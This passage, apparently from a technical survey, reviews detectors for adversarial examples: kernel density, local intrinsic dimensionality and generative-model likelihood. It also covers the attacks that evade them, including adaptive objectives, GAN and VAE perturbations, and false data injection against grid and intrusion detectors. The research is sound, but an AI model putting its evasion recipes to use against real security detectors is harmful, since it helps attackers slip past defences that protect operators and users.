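where the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ of class t, and φ(x) is the list of features in the network's last hidden layer. A training input with identical features adds 1 to the sum, one at distance σ adds 0.37, and one at distance 2σ adds only 0.02. A low total makes the input suspicious.

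The bandwidth σ sets how far each training input's influence reaches, much as eps does in DBSCAN. If σ is too small, the density has gaps between neighbouring training inputs, and if it is too large, differences in density blur. Feinman and colleagues recommend the σ that makes the training data most likely but do not report the values they used. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) later tuned σ in the same score for the best detection. They got 3.79 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for SVHN, so the right value differs more than tenfold between datasets and networks.

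Feinman and colleagues expected the density score to fail on inputs that land very close to the wrong class's sheet, so they added a second score for uncertainty. To compute it, they ran the network 50 times, with random neurons switched off each time, and measured how much the answers varied. They combined the two scores using a logistic regression trained on normal, noisy and adversarial images.

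They tested four methods of attack:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by the same amount, in the direction that raises the model's error.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps of this kind. One version stops at the first wrong answer, and another continues for a fixed number of steps.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only the pixels with the most effect.
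- The C&W attack, named after its inventors Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

The detector that combined density and uncertainty reached an AUC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN. For density alone, Ma and colleagues measured AUCs from 0.69 to 0.99 on MNIST and from 0.65 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. FGSM, the crudest of the attacks, was the hardest to detect on CIFAR-10.

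One of Feinman et al.'s own experiments pointed to the weakness. They followed a few MNIST digits through the steps of a BIM attack and computed each digit's density relative to its true class and to the wrong class. Density fell for the true class and rose for the wrong one, and the two curves usually crossed near the point where the model changed its prediction. The attack was already moving the digits towards a dense region, even though it was not designed to.

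Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this detector along with nine others. They began with a fixed attack, which the density score detected on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. It failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density among training images of the wrong class than their originals had among those of the right class.

This is the opposite of what Feinman and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, where 92% of the C&W images were less dense than their originals. The size of the changes may explain part of the difference. Feinman's version of the attack changes few pixels, but by large amounts, with a mean distance of 2.70 from the original image. Carlini and Wagner report a mean distance of 0.17 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, which is less than one step per colour value on the scale from 0 to 255. But Ma and colleagues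 also used a C&W attack on CIFAR-10, apparently with small changes spread over the whole image, and still got an AUC of 0.91 for density alone. The networks also differed, and the bandwidths probably did too. If such choices can reverse the effect, a good result on one network is weak evidence that density will detect attacks on another.

On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner needed an adaptive attack. The ordinary C&W attack minimises the squared distance from the original plus a term ℓ that is high while the classifier still gives an answer other than the attacker's. They added a term for the detector:

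minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + max(−log K(x′) − m, 0))

Here m is the median of −log K over the training data. The new term falls to zero once the altered digit is as dense as a typical training digit, so the attack does not push its density any higher. They first ran the ordinary attack to get a wrong answer, then started this second search from the result.

The attack evaded the detector on MNIST, but the detector gave some protection because the attack had to make larger changes. The mean distance from the original rose from 2.05 to 3.81. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is like changing every pixel by 0.14 instead of 0.07. At that size, people began to notice that something was wrong with the digits.

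Keeping the detector's data secret did not help. Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker the other 5%, which the attacker used to build a separate density estimate. Digits designed to evade this estimate also evaded the defender's, with no increase in their distance from the original images.

Carlini and Wagner think the score does better on MNIST because it is essentially a nearest-neighbour classifier, and earlier work had found that a similar classifier resists attack on MNIST. Another reason they give for not relying on MNIST is that pixels near the border of its images are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks change them slightly. Another of the ten detectors relied on this quirk and was useless on CIFAR-10. Researchers have nevertheless kept using Feinman's density score, including on network traffic.

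### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

The attack on kernel density is one case of a general recipe. Let L be the classifier's loss, which is high when its answer is wrong, and let s be the detection score, which is high when the input looks suspicious. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that will

maximise L(x + δ) − λ · s(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ B

where B is the limit on the size of the perturbation and λ is the weight on the detector. If both L and s are smooth, the attacker can apply projected gradient descent (PGD) to the whole expression.

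With λ at zero, the recipe gives a fixed attack. With a very large λ, it produces an image that looks normal to the detector but that the classifier gets right, so the attack fails. The useful values lie in between, and an attacker can try several. Many versions replace s with the amount by which it exceeds the alarm threshold, because an input only has to pass the detector. Carlini and Wagner's version has such a cut-off, and it also minimises the size of the change instead of fixing a limit. Later attackers found other ways to balance fooling the classifier against passing the detector.

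The method used to defeat these detectors predates them. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) added a weighted density term that pulls attack inputs towards known legitimate samples. They called it the mimicry component and noted its drawback, which is that the search no longer takes the most direct route to a wrong answer.

The attacker's choice of formula can decide whether an attack succeeds. When Carlini and Wagner attacked Feinman's uncertainty score, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images made with their first combined formula. That formula failed because the uncertainty score depends on the network's output probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single constant could balance the score against the size of the change to the image. They then looked for images that many copies of the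 network, each with some units randomly removed, all misclassified in the same way, since such agreement makes the uncertainty low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Uncertainty still held up better than density. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed a change about five times larger than without the detector, although people still could not see it. Carlini and Wagner call the uncertainty score the only one of the ten defences that they did not completely break. They attacked Feinman's two scores separately, so their results do not show how large a change the combined detector would have required.

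### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues argued that density is the wrong thing to measure. They constructed an example in which a normal point and an adversarial one have the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same mean distance to them and the same kernel density. The two points differ only in how their neighbours are arranged. They proposed measuring the arrangement with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many dimensions the data has around a point.

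The idea comes from volume. If the radius of a ball doubles, its volume grows 2 times on a line, 4 times on a plane and 8 times in ordinary space. The growth rate therefore reveals the dimension, and counting data points can take the place of measuring volume. With r₁ to r_k as the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]

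where the sum runs over all k neighbours. Suppose that a point has neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. The estimate is 1.7. Another point has neighbours at 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. The mean distance is again 0.625, but the estimate is 8.5, because the count of neighbours jumps from zero to four over a short stretch. Multiplying all the distances by ten leaves both estimates unchanged, so LID does not measure density at all, even though it uses the same nearest-neighbour distances.

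Ma and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to have high values for two reasons. First, normal images lie on a sheet with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, but an attacker can usually change every pixel and so move the image off the sheet in any direction. Second, an adversarial input is likely to have neighbours from more than one class, which lie on different sheets and together span more dimensions than any one sheet.

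They computed the estimate at every layer of the network, which gave 26 numbers for each CIFAR-10 image, and trained a logistic regression on them. To save time, they looked for the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of only 100 normal images. The table shows AUCs on CIFAR-10 for LID and for Feinman's scores. In each row, the detectors were trained and tested on the same kind of attack.

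| Attack | Kernel density | Density and uncertainty | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| BIM, stopping at the first wrong answer | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| BIM, fixed number of steps | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| JSMA | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| C&W | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

LID also did well on unfamiliar attacks. After training on FGSM alone, the detector scored between 0.82 and 0.93 on the other four.

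Ma and colleagues then tested their own adaptive attack, which added LID to the C&W objective, on 1,000 images from each dataset. The attack failed on every image against the full detector and on 96% to 100% of the images against a simpler detector that used only one layer. They concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective does not make detection harder.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) instead attributes this failure to the attack's search getting stuck. The attack had no limit on the size of the change, so an attacker could in principle replace a picture of a cat with a genuine picture of a dog, which the classifier would label a dog and the detector would usually accept. A perfect search would therefore succeed almost every time, so a success rate of zero does not show whether evasive inputs exist.

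The search got stuck because the nearest neighbours kept changing. At each step, the attack computes a direction that lowers LID relative to the k images nearest at that moment. Once the input moves, other images become the nearest, and that direction no longer lowers LID. The adaptive attack on SpaNN, the patch detector, may have got stuck for a similar reason.

Athalye and colleagues defeated the LID detector without repairing the adaptive attack. They ignored the detector and made high-confidence adversarial images, which the classifier assigns to the wrong class by a wide margin. No pixel changed by more than 0.015 of its range, or about 4 steps out of 255, yet the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 2%. The detector passed 97% of these images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images, so its detection rate was 3% at a false positive rate of 2%.

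LID failed against a fixed attack, which is worse than failing against an adaptive one. Ma and colleagues had used each attack with its default settings and left the effect of confidence for future work. They also told Athalye and colleagues that they intended LID only as a way to study adversarial inputs, not as a defence. But the result also counts against that use, and Athalye and colleagues ask whether a high LID is a property of adversarial inputs in general or a by-product of certain attacks.

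An image's position relative to the class boundary cannot fully explain the failure. An image that the classifier only just gets wrong lies between two classes and has neighbours from both, while a high-confidence image lies deep inside the wrong class and has neighbours from that class alone. But BIM with a fixed number of steps also pushes images well past the boundary, and LID detected those almost perfectly. BIM may overshoot, carrying images beyond the region where the wrong class's training images lie.

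Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, also varied the confidence of the attack, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found LID to be of limited use. They add that LID is ineffective when the attacker makes the adversarial images on a different network and then transfers them, which requires no access to the classifier.

### Likelihood under a generative model

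Some generative models compute a probability for any image, which gives a more direct test of whether the image is normal. Song, Kim and colleagues (2017) used a PixelCNN in *PixelDefend*, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities together. They claimed that adversarial examples lie mainly in low-probability regions of the training distribution, regardless of the attack or the targeted model.

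Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, first confirmed the claim for a fixed attack. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the number of bits an ideal compression program based on the model would need for each colour value, so more probable images need fewer bits. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.02 bits under their PixelCNN. An alarm threshold of 4.68 bits flagged 1% of normal images and 99.7% of adversarial images made with PGD, which could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

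Such faint changes stand out because a PixelCNN assigns higher probability to images whose neighbouring pixels fit together, and an ordinary perturbation adds fine noise that the model cannot predict. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an extra 1.66 bits for each comes to about 5,100 bits. This makes the image far less probable under the model, even though people overlook the noise.

Uesato and colleagues then added the likelihood to the attacker's objective with a weight λ, as in the general recipe, and ran PGD again. At the same threshold and 1% false positive rate, the detection rate fell from 99.7% to 0%. The new adversarial images had higher likelihoods than the originals. The attack probably does this by smoothing away some of the original's natural grain, which raises the likelihood more than the rest of the perturbation lowers it.

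In principle, a detector could also flag images that are too probable. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, suggested adding a second threshold to their detector for this purpose but did not test it. An attacker who knew about the threshold could aim for an ordinary likelihood instead of the highest one.

The main defence in *PixelDefend* "purifies" images instead of flagging adversarial ones. It searches near each image for the most probable one and passes that to the classifier. This long search makes gradients hard to compute, and the attacks in the original tests did not overcome this difficulty. Uesato and colleagues used an attack that needs no gradients, which tries small random changes and estimates from the results which way to move. It cut the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 10%. Athalye and colleagues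 ran the purification as usual but computed gradients as if it left the image unchanged, which lowered accuracy to 9%.

Both methods apply to DBSCAN, whose labels have no useful gradients either. An attacker can estimate the effect of small changes by trial, or replace the clustering with a smooth approximation when computing the direction of each step. The lack of gradients makes a detector harder to attack, but inputs that evade it still exist.

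### How much deception the attacker gives up for stealth

Li and colleagues report results at several values of λ, showing how the attacker's two goals trade off. They studied generative classifiers, which learn how probable an image is within each class and assign it to the class that fits best. Their classifiers are built on variational autoencoders, so a short code links the label and the image. In the GBZ model, the code determines both the label and the image, while in GBY the label determines the code, which determines the image.

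The detector uses the same probabilities. It rejects an image if the joint probability of the image and its predicted label is unusually low, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%. Because the classifier and the detector share one model of the data, it should be harder to fool the classifier without triggering the detector.

The tests below use MNIST, and the attacks can change each pixel by up to 0.2 of its range. These classifiers draw random codes each time they run. The first attack on each model ignores this randomness, and the others average over several draws. The last column is the share of images that fool the classifier multiplied by the share of those that the detector misses.

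| Model and attack | Weight λ on the detector | Classifier accuracy | Detection rate among successful attacks | Fools both, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ, ignoring random codes | 0 | 57.4% | 66.3% | 14% |
| GBZ, averaging over codes | 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| GBZ, averaging over codes | 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| GBZ, averaging over codes | 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| GBZ, averaging over codes | 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |
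| GBY, ignoring random codes | 0 | 35.9% | 79.3% | 13% |
| GBY, averaging over codes | 0 | 22.0% | 91.9% | 6% |
| GBY, averaging over codes | 0.1 | 52.0% | 66.9% | 16% |
| GBY, averaging over codes | 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| GBY, averaging over codes | 10 | 93.3% | 17.2% | 6% |

As the weight rises from 0 to 10, the detection rate falls from about 91% to 12% for GBZ and from 92% to 17% for GBY. But the classifier also labels more images correctly, because the attacker gives up some ability to fool it in order to avoid detection. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack cannot defeat the classifier and the detector at the same time.

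The last column supports a weaker conclusion. With a weight of 1, the attack gets past both the classifier and the detector on 22% of images, nearly four times as many as when it averages over codes but ignores the detector. An attacker can also choose the best weight for each image, and Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting results this way. That would put the share between 22% and about 50%, depending on how far the successes at different weights overlap. The defence still stops at least half of these attacks, which is much better than a PixelCNN added to an ordinary classifier. GBZ and GBY have exactly the same two figures at a weight of 1, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

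The defence did much worse on colour photographs. Li and colleagues repeated the attack on a reduced version of CIFAR-10 with only aeroplanes and frogs, and allowed changes of up to 0.1 of the range, which people can see. Accuracy was around 60% for GBZ and 30% for GBY, and detection rates were only about 6% and 1%. The attack therefore both fooled the classifier and escaped detection on more than a third of images for GBZ and more than two thirds for GBY. Changing λ from 0.1 to 10,000 made almost no difference. Li and colleagues suspect that the attack found the same "hole" each time, where the model assigns a high density to abnormal images.

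### Why wrong answers also occur in dense regions

These attacks work only if the network misclassifies some inputs that lie in dense regions, and such inputs are not rare. The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked has 91.5% accuracy, so it misclassifies 8.5% of ordinary test images. Those images come from the ordinary data distribution, so a detector with a low false positive rate should accept most of them. The attacker only has to find a similar error close to a particular image.

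Evading the detector is easiest when it measures density in the features of the classifier it protects, because the classifier bases its answer on those same features. If a picture of a cat has the features of a typical dog, the classifier labels it a dog and the detector measures a high density of dogs around it, even if the picture still looks like a cat.

Such pictures should exist because an attacker can adjust more colour values than there are features to match. For example, an image might have 3,072 colour values and a network 500 features in its last hidden layer. A small change δ to the pixels moves the features by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how strongly each feature responds to each colour value. To move the features to a chosen place, the attacker has to solve 500 equations with 3,072 unknowns. If the equations are independent, the pixels can still change in 2,572 directions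 without affecting the features, which helps the attacker find a solution with small changes. The approximation holds only for small changes, so an actual attack repeats the calculation many times. Whether the total change stays faint depends on how strongly the network amplifies small differences, and adversarial examples exist because networks amplify some of them a great deal.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared the representations of adversarial and real images in the last convolutional layer of several networks. Many adversarial images were far from real images of their original class, and the great majority were close to real images of the attacker's target class.

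A PixelCNN does not share the classifier's features, so this argument does not apply to it directly. But its learned density is only an estimate, and an attacker may be able to exploit the places where it is wrong. A generative model can also produce images that fool a classifier. Athalye and colleagues showed this with a GAN trained on MNIST. They searched the codes that the generator turns into digits for one whose output was close to a given digit but received the wrong label. They found one every time, and the changes were only about 46% larger than when the search was not restricted to the generator's outputs.

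Even a perfect estimate of density can miss adversarial inputs. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial dataset with a known distribution, in which a model must tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lies on. Density is uniform on each sphere, so a misclassified point lies in a region as dense as any correctly classified point on the same sphere. They searched only on the sphere and still found errors close to most data points, even for models that were wrong on fewer than one point in 10 million. They also proved that if a model misclassifies any small fixed share of a sphere, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of dimensions n grows.

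The reason is a peculiarity of high-dimensional spheres. Suppose a model is wrong on a round cap that covers 1% of a sphere of radius 1. In three dimensions, a point on the equator, midway between the centre of the cap and the opposite pole, is 1.27 from the edge of the cap. In 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies close to the equator, so the cap has to extend almost to the equator to cover 1% of it. The same point is then only 0.10 from the edge, and half of all points on the sphere are at least that close to an error. Two random points on the sphere, by comparison, are about 1.41 apart.

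For this dataset, Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a model can become much more robust only by making fewer errors. The proof does not apply to real images, which do not lie on spheres and whose exact distribution is unknown. The distance to the nearest error in a dense region also varies from case to case. On MNIST, the density score nearly doubled the change an attacker had to make, but on CIFAR-10 it did not stop even attackers who were unaware of it.

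## Perturbations from a GAN against an anomaly detector

Carlini and Wagner, and others who attacked density scores in 2017 and 2018, mostly searched for each adversarial input separately. An attacker can instead train a network once to produce perturbations, and use a GAN to keep the perturbed inputs close to normal data. No published experiment appears to have measured DBSCAN's detection rate before and after attackers strengthened their perturbations with a GAN or a variational autoencoder (VAE), so the evidence comes from related detectors.

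### How the generator learns its perturbations

To make adversarial inputs, a GAN's generator takes a normal input instead of a random code, and outputs a change to add to it. AdvGAN, an attack from 2018, does this to fool image classifiers. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, adapted the design to attack networks that group images without any labels. Their generator G learns to minimise the average, over all images x, of

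log(1 − D(x + G(x))) − a · ‖M(x) − M(x + G(x))‖ + c · max(‖G(x)‖ − B, 0)

Here D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real, and M(x) lists the probabilities with which the target model assigns x to each cluster. The first term falls as D rises for the altered image. The second rewards a large shift in the cluster probabilities, whereas an attack on a classifier would reward a wrong label. The third penalises changes larger than B. The constants a and c set the weights. Because the discriminator keeps training too, the generator has to keep removing whatever distinguishes its images from real ones.

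Chhabra and colleagues sent the target between about 2,000 and 11,000 batches of 256 images while training the generator. Once trained, the generator can alter a new image without querying the target again.

### Why the discriminator favours dense regions

For a given generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p is the density of real images at x and q is the density of altered ones. Where real images are nine times as common as altered ones, D is 0.9 and the generator's first term is log 0.1, or −2.3. Where they are only a ninth as common, D is 0.1 and the term is −0.1. The generator therefore gains by moving its images from the second kind of place to the first. It doesn't need to know about the detector, because p describes the normal data, which is also what a density-based detector tries to measure.

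*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (2018) reports that the discriminator of a GAN trained only on real images gave adversarial images lower scores than unaltered ones on every dataset tested. The scores also tracked the severity of the attack. A generator that has to raise such a score must therefore remove some of the traces that a detector could use.

The effect is only a tendency, though, because the discriminator responds to the ratio of the two densities. If altered images crowd into one dense region, their density q rises there and the advantage shrinks, which pushes them towards an ordinary density rather than the highest possible one. A discriminator like this one also ignores class. A picture of a cat that the target mistakes for a dog can pass the discriminator by resembling cats, but Feinman's kernel density score would compare the picture with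 dogs. The discriminator also usually takes pixels as input, while most detectors measure distance between features.

Chhabra and colleagues set a to between 5 and 30 for the five models whose settings they list together. Two lists of probabilities can be at most √2 apart, so the second term can reach about 42 when a is 30. Going from an image that the discriminator recognises with certainty to one where it can only guess changes the total by only 0.69. If the training followed the printed formula, the discriminator had little influence until the attack term levelled off, though it could then still affect the choice between perturbations that fooled the target equally well.

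Refining an attack helps it evade detection only up to a point. *Generative Adversarial Evasion and Out-of-Distribution Detection for UAV Cyber-Attacks* (2025) refined generated attacks on a drone's intrusion detection system in small steps. The best compromise was 35 steps, since too few left the attacks easy to detect and too many moved them away from normal data again.

### Six clustering models and one anomaly detector

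The attackers in the 2022 study knew the dataset but not which model they faced. They could send it images and read the cluster probabilities. The targets were six deep clustering models (CC, MiCE, NNM, SCAN, SPICE and RUC), of which RUC was designed to resist adversarial inputs. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which has more classes, and STL-10, which has larger images.

Chhabra and colleagues measured clustering quality by normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the true classes and 1 if they match perfectly. NMI fell sharply for every model on every dataset. Most altered images ended up in a few clusters. SPICE, for example, put most of the altered STL-10 images in its "cat" cluster. Nobody tested either detection rule on these images, but a detector that applied the isolation rule to the model's outputs would probably pass them, while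 the tight-cluster rule might detect the sudden concentration.

The attack also worked against Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs by person. Chhabra and colleagues could not see its cluster probabilities, so they trained the generator against their own CC model and uploaded the resulting images. The service's NMI fell from about 0.97 to 0.62.

As a defence, they tried SSD, an anomaly detector from 2021. SSD learns features from unlabelled images and uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a new image lies from the normal ones. This is the distance from the centre of the data, scaled by the data's spread in each direction. If the data forms a single bell-shaped cloud, a larger distance always means a lower density. SSD is therefore related to DBSCAN, but it can't follow clusters of arbitrary shape.

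Chhabra and colleagues report the number of attacked images and the number that SSD flagged, averaged over 100 random mixtures of clean and attacked images. The detection rates below are calculated from those counts.

| Model | NMI on CIFAR-10, before | NMI on CIFAR-10, after | SSD detection, CIFAR-10 | SSD detection, CIFAR-100 | SSD detection, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.70 | 0.01 | 5.1% | 6.0% | 17.7% |
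| MiCE | 0.73 | 0.20 | 21.5% | 13.2% | 26.0% |
| NNM | 0.75 | 0.30 | 32.3% | 37.6% | 14.5% |
| SCAN | 0.71 | 0.27 | 5.1% | 19.3% | 3.4% |
| SPICE | 0.85 | 0.23 | 5.1% | 29.9% | 3.5% |
| RUC | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.9% | 9.9% | 5.3% |

SSD flagged about 14% of the attacked images on average, and fewer than 1% in the attacker's best case, RUC on CIFAR-10. The paper does not report how many clean images SSD flagged. It mentions only a "95 percentile cutoff", which probably means a threshold that lets 95% of normal images pass, giving a false positive rate of about 5%. The cutoff can't be the 95th percentile of the mixed test set, because SSD would then have flagged only 400 of the 8,000 images, and it flagged nearly 1,900 attacked images for NNM on CIFAR-100.

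Nobody measured SSD's false positive rate, but if it was 5%, a detector that raised alarms at random at the same rate would also have caught 5% of the attacks. SSD did no better than that against CC, SCAN and SPICE on CIFAR-10, and it did worse in three of the 18 cases. In those three, SSD may have scored the altered images as more normal than real ones, but that depends on its actual false positive rate.

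### Whether the GAN lowered the detection rate

These results do not show that the GAN was responsible, because the study ran no other attack against SSD. It compared the GAN with SPSA, the gradient-free attack that Uesato and colleagues used on *PixelDefend*, but only on clustering quality. With 400 queries each, the better version of SPSA lowered SPICE's NMI on CIFAR-10 from 0.85 to 0.64, and the GAN lowered it to 0.24.

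Even that comparison probably favoured the GAN, which could change each colour value by up to 0.22 against SPICE. SPSA could change each value by only 0.03 (8 steps out of 255), the limit from a public CIFAR-10 challenge. The paper does not state the scale of the 0.22. If the pixel values were standardised first, as is common, 0.22 would be about 0.05 of the full range, still more than SPSA's limit.

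Some detectors catch ordinary perturbations well. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports AUCs of 0.993 and 0.994 against two gradient-based attacks that weren't designed to evade its detector. But it tested a different detector on different images, so its results can't replace the missing test of SSD.

Chhabra and colleagues credit the limit on the size of the perturbation rather than the discriminator, but their results suggest that size is not the whole explanation. On CIFAR-100, they used almost the same limits against MiCE and NNM (5.50 and 5.41 in total, and 0.1 per colour value), yet SSD flagged 13% of the images in one case and 38% in the other.

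Weak evidence also suggests that the discriminator helped the images evade SSD. On average, SSD flagged 10% of the images for CC, where the attack term had a weight of 5, and 13% for SPICE, where the weight was 10. It flagged 19% for MiCE, NNM and SCAN, where the weight was 30 and the discriminator therefore counted for less. However, the target models and perturbation limits also differed, so isolating the discriminator's effect would require retraining the generator without it, under the same limits, and running SSD on the results.

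A smaller test in the same paper may have underestimated how well a detector can work. Chhabra and colleagues attacked a clustering model on MNIST, reduced each image to ten features, and looked for outliers with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data varies. Among 60,000 clean and 60,000 attacked images, the method found 12,000 of the attacked ones, or 20%, and it found 11,981 when they attacked a second model.

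Both counts are almost exactly a tenth of the 120,000 images. Some widely used outlier-detection software flags the most unusual 10% of its input by default. If the researchers kept such a default, the method could detect at most 20% of the attacks, and nearly every image it flagged was an attack. A looser threshold might then have caught many more. This is a guess from the numbers, since the paper does not give the setting.

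### Before and after a variational autoencoder

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a before-and-after test, though it uses tabular data instead of images and a VAE instead of a GAN. The researchers attacked classifiers on six public datasets, including census records and features of phishing websites. They compared attacks that change a record directly with attacks that change its short code inside a VAE and then decode the result. They chose a VAE because their GAN reproduced categorical values poorly. On the census data, the GAN got 12% of them right, compared with 99% for the VAE.

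They again test for outliers with the Mahalanobis distance, this time between a record's code and the codes of the training data. The table gives the results for an ordinary neural network classifier. PGD is the many-step attack that other researchers used on images. The minimal-change attack, modelled on Carlini and Wagner's, also penalises the size of the change to the code.

| Dataset | Flagged, PGD on the record | Flagged, PGD in the VAE | Flagged, minimal-change attack in the VAE | Fools classifier and passes, PGD on the record | Fools classifier and passes, minimal-change attack in the VAE |
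|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 78.2% | 79.4% | 16.5% | 20.8% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | 100% | 77.4% | 17.8% | 0% | 80.6% |
| German (credit) | 21.3% | 7.4% | 0% | 70.4% | 9.4% |
| Electricity | 0% | 9.3% | 3.0% | 62.6% | 77.8% |
| PenDigits | 0.5% | 6.4% | 5.5% | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| Covertype (forests) | 100% | 46.3% | 36.1% | 0% | 56.7% |

On the phishing data, the share flagged fell from 100% to 18%, and the attack still fooled the classifier 98% of the time. On Electricity and PenDigits, the direct attack already passed the detector almost every time, so the VAE could not improve on it, and the share flagged rose slightly. On the German credit data, the VAE attack passed every time but rarely fooled the classifier. The VAE reproduced the records badly because it had only 1,000 to learn from.

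The two PGD columns come closest to isolating the effect of the VAE because they use the same search method. Running PGD in the VAE's latent space instead of directly on the records cut the share flagged by about half on Covertype and by about a quarter on the phishing data. It did not lower the share on the census data, where only the minimal-change attack produced a large drop. Keeping the change small may therefore have mattered more than the generative model. Running the minimal-change attack directly on the records would have settled this, but He and colleagues did not do so. The PGD comparison is also imperfect because the same numerical limit can allow a much larger change in one space than in the other.

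The outlier test has two problems. For the VAE attacks, He and colleagues measure the altered code rather than the code a detector would get by encoding the finished record. The minimal-change attack also keeps changes small in the same space where the test measures distance, an advantage it might not have against an independent detector.

The threshold also seems too lenient. The test should let 95% of normal records pass, but the published formula compares the distance, instead of its square, with the chi-squared limit. For Electricity, where each code has eight numbers, this sets the limit on the distance at 15.5 instead of 3.9. That would explain why the test flagged none of the 500 Electricity records that PGD altered, since a 5% false positive rate should produce about 25 alarms on 500 unaltered records. The figures are better evidence of how the attacks rank than of how often a properly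 set detector would catch them.

### Power-grid readings, with and without a GAN

In *DeeBBAA*, Bhattacharjee, Saha and colleagues (2023) altered power readings that a grid operator uses to estimate voltages, in simulated grids with 39 and 118 nodes. They trained a substitute network, not a GAN, to imitate the operator's calculation using past readings from part of the grid, and then solved for a change of limited size that would shift its estimates as far as possible. They used no information about the detectors.

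Two of the 14 detectors tested are relevant here. DAGMM compresses the readings with an autoencoder, fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the compressed data and flags points in low-density regions. It missed at least 70% of the attacks in every setting. The stated 2% false alarm rate applies to the conventional and statistical tests but not to DAGMM, so it is hard to judge how strict DAGMM was.

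The other detector works much like counting DBSCAN's core points. It marks sensors whose readings have jumped unusually far, links marked sensors that are neighbours in the grid, and raises an alarm if enough marked sensors have many links. It missed more than 80% of the attacks, except when the attacker made the largest changes to every available reading. An attacker could therefore avoid it by changing fewer readings or changing them less.

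An attack can thus evade a density-based detector most of the time without a generative model. But evasion rates mean little without a measure of damage, since an attacker who changes nothing will usually go undetected. Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. They ran four attacks with GANs and four without on a simulated 300-node grid, against the same ten detectors, each set to a 5% false positive rate.

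The paper's GAN evaded the detectors 84% of the time on average. It scored 18.7% on a measure that combines evasion with the resulting error in the operator's estimate of demand, while the best of the seven other attacks scored 5.6%. All ten detectors learned from labelled examples of attacks, so the result is only weak evidence of how density-based detectors would perform.

The designs still help explain why a GAN alone may not be enough. Two of the rival GANs generate a full set of readings without using the current ones, but the attacker can overwrite only the sensors they control. The resulting mixture of generated and real readings may look abnormal even if the generated set looks normal by itself. The new GAN starts from the current readings and learns from past data how power and voltage change together, which helps its changes fit the readings that the attacker cannot alter.

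## Network traffic altered by a diffusion model

Few studies have run the same attack with and without a generative model against the same detector. He and colleagues did so on tabular records, using PGD and a VAE. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) compares three ordinary attacks on network traffic with versions of them guided by a diffusion model. One of its two detectors is density-based and uses Feinman's kernel density score.

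### Why traffic features cannot change freely

The target is a network intrusion detection system, which watches traffic for signs of an attack. Software groups packets into flows, which are exchanges between two machines, and computes several dozen statistics for each flow, such as the shortest packet length or the average time between packets. A neural network classifier then labels each flow benign or malicious. An adversarial input is usually a malicious flow that the classifier labels benign. Kumar and colleagues also count the reverse, a benign flow labeled malicious, which could lead a defender to block legitimate traffic.

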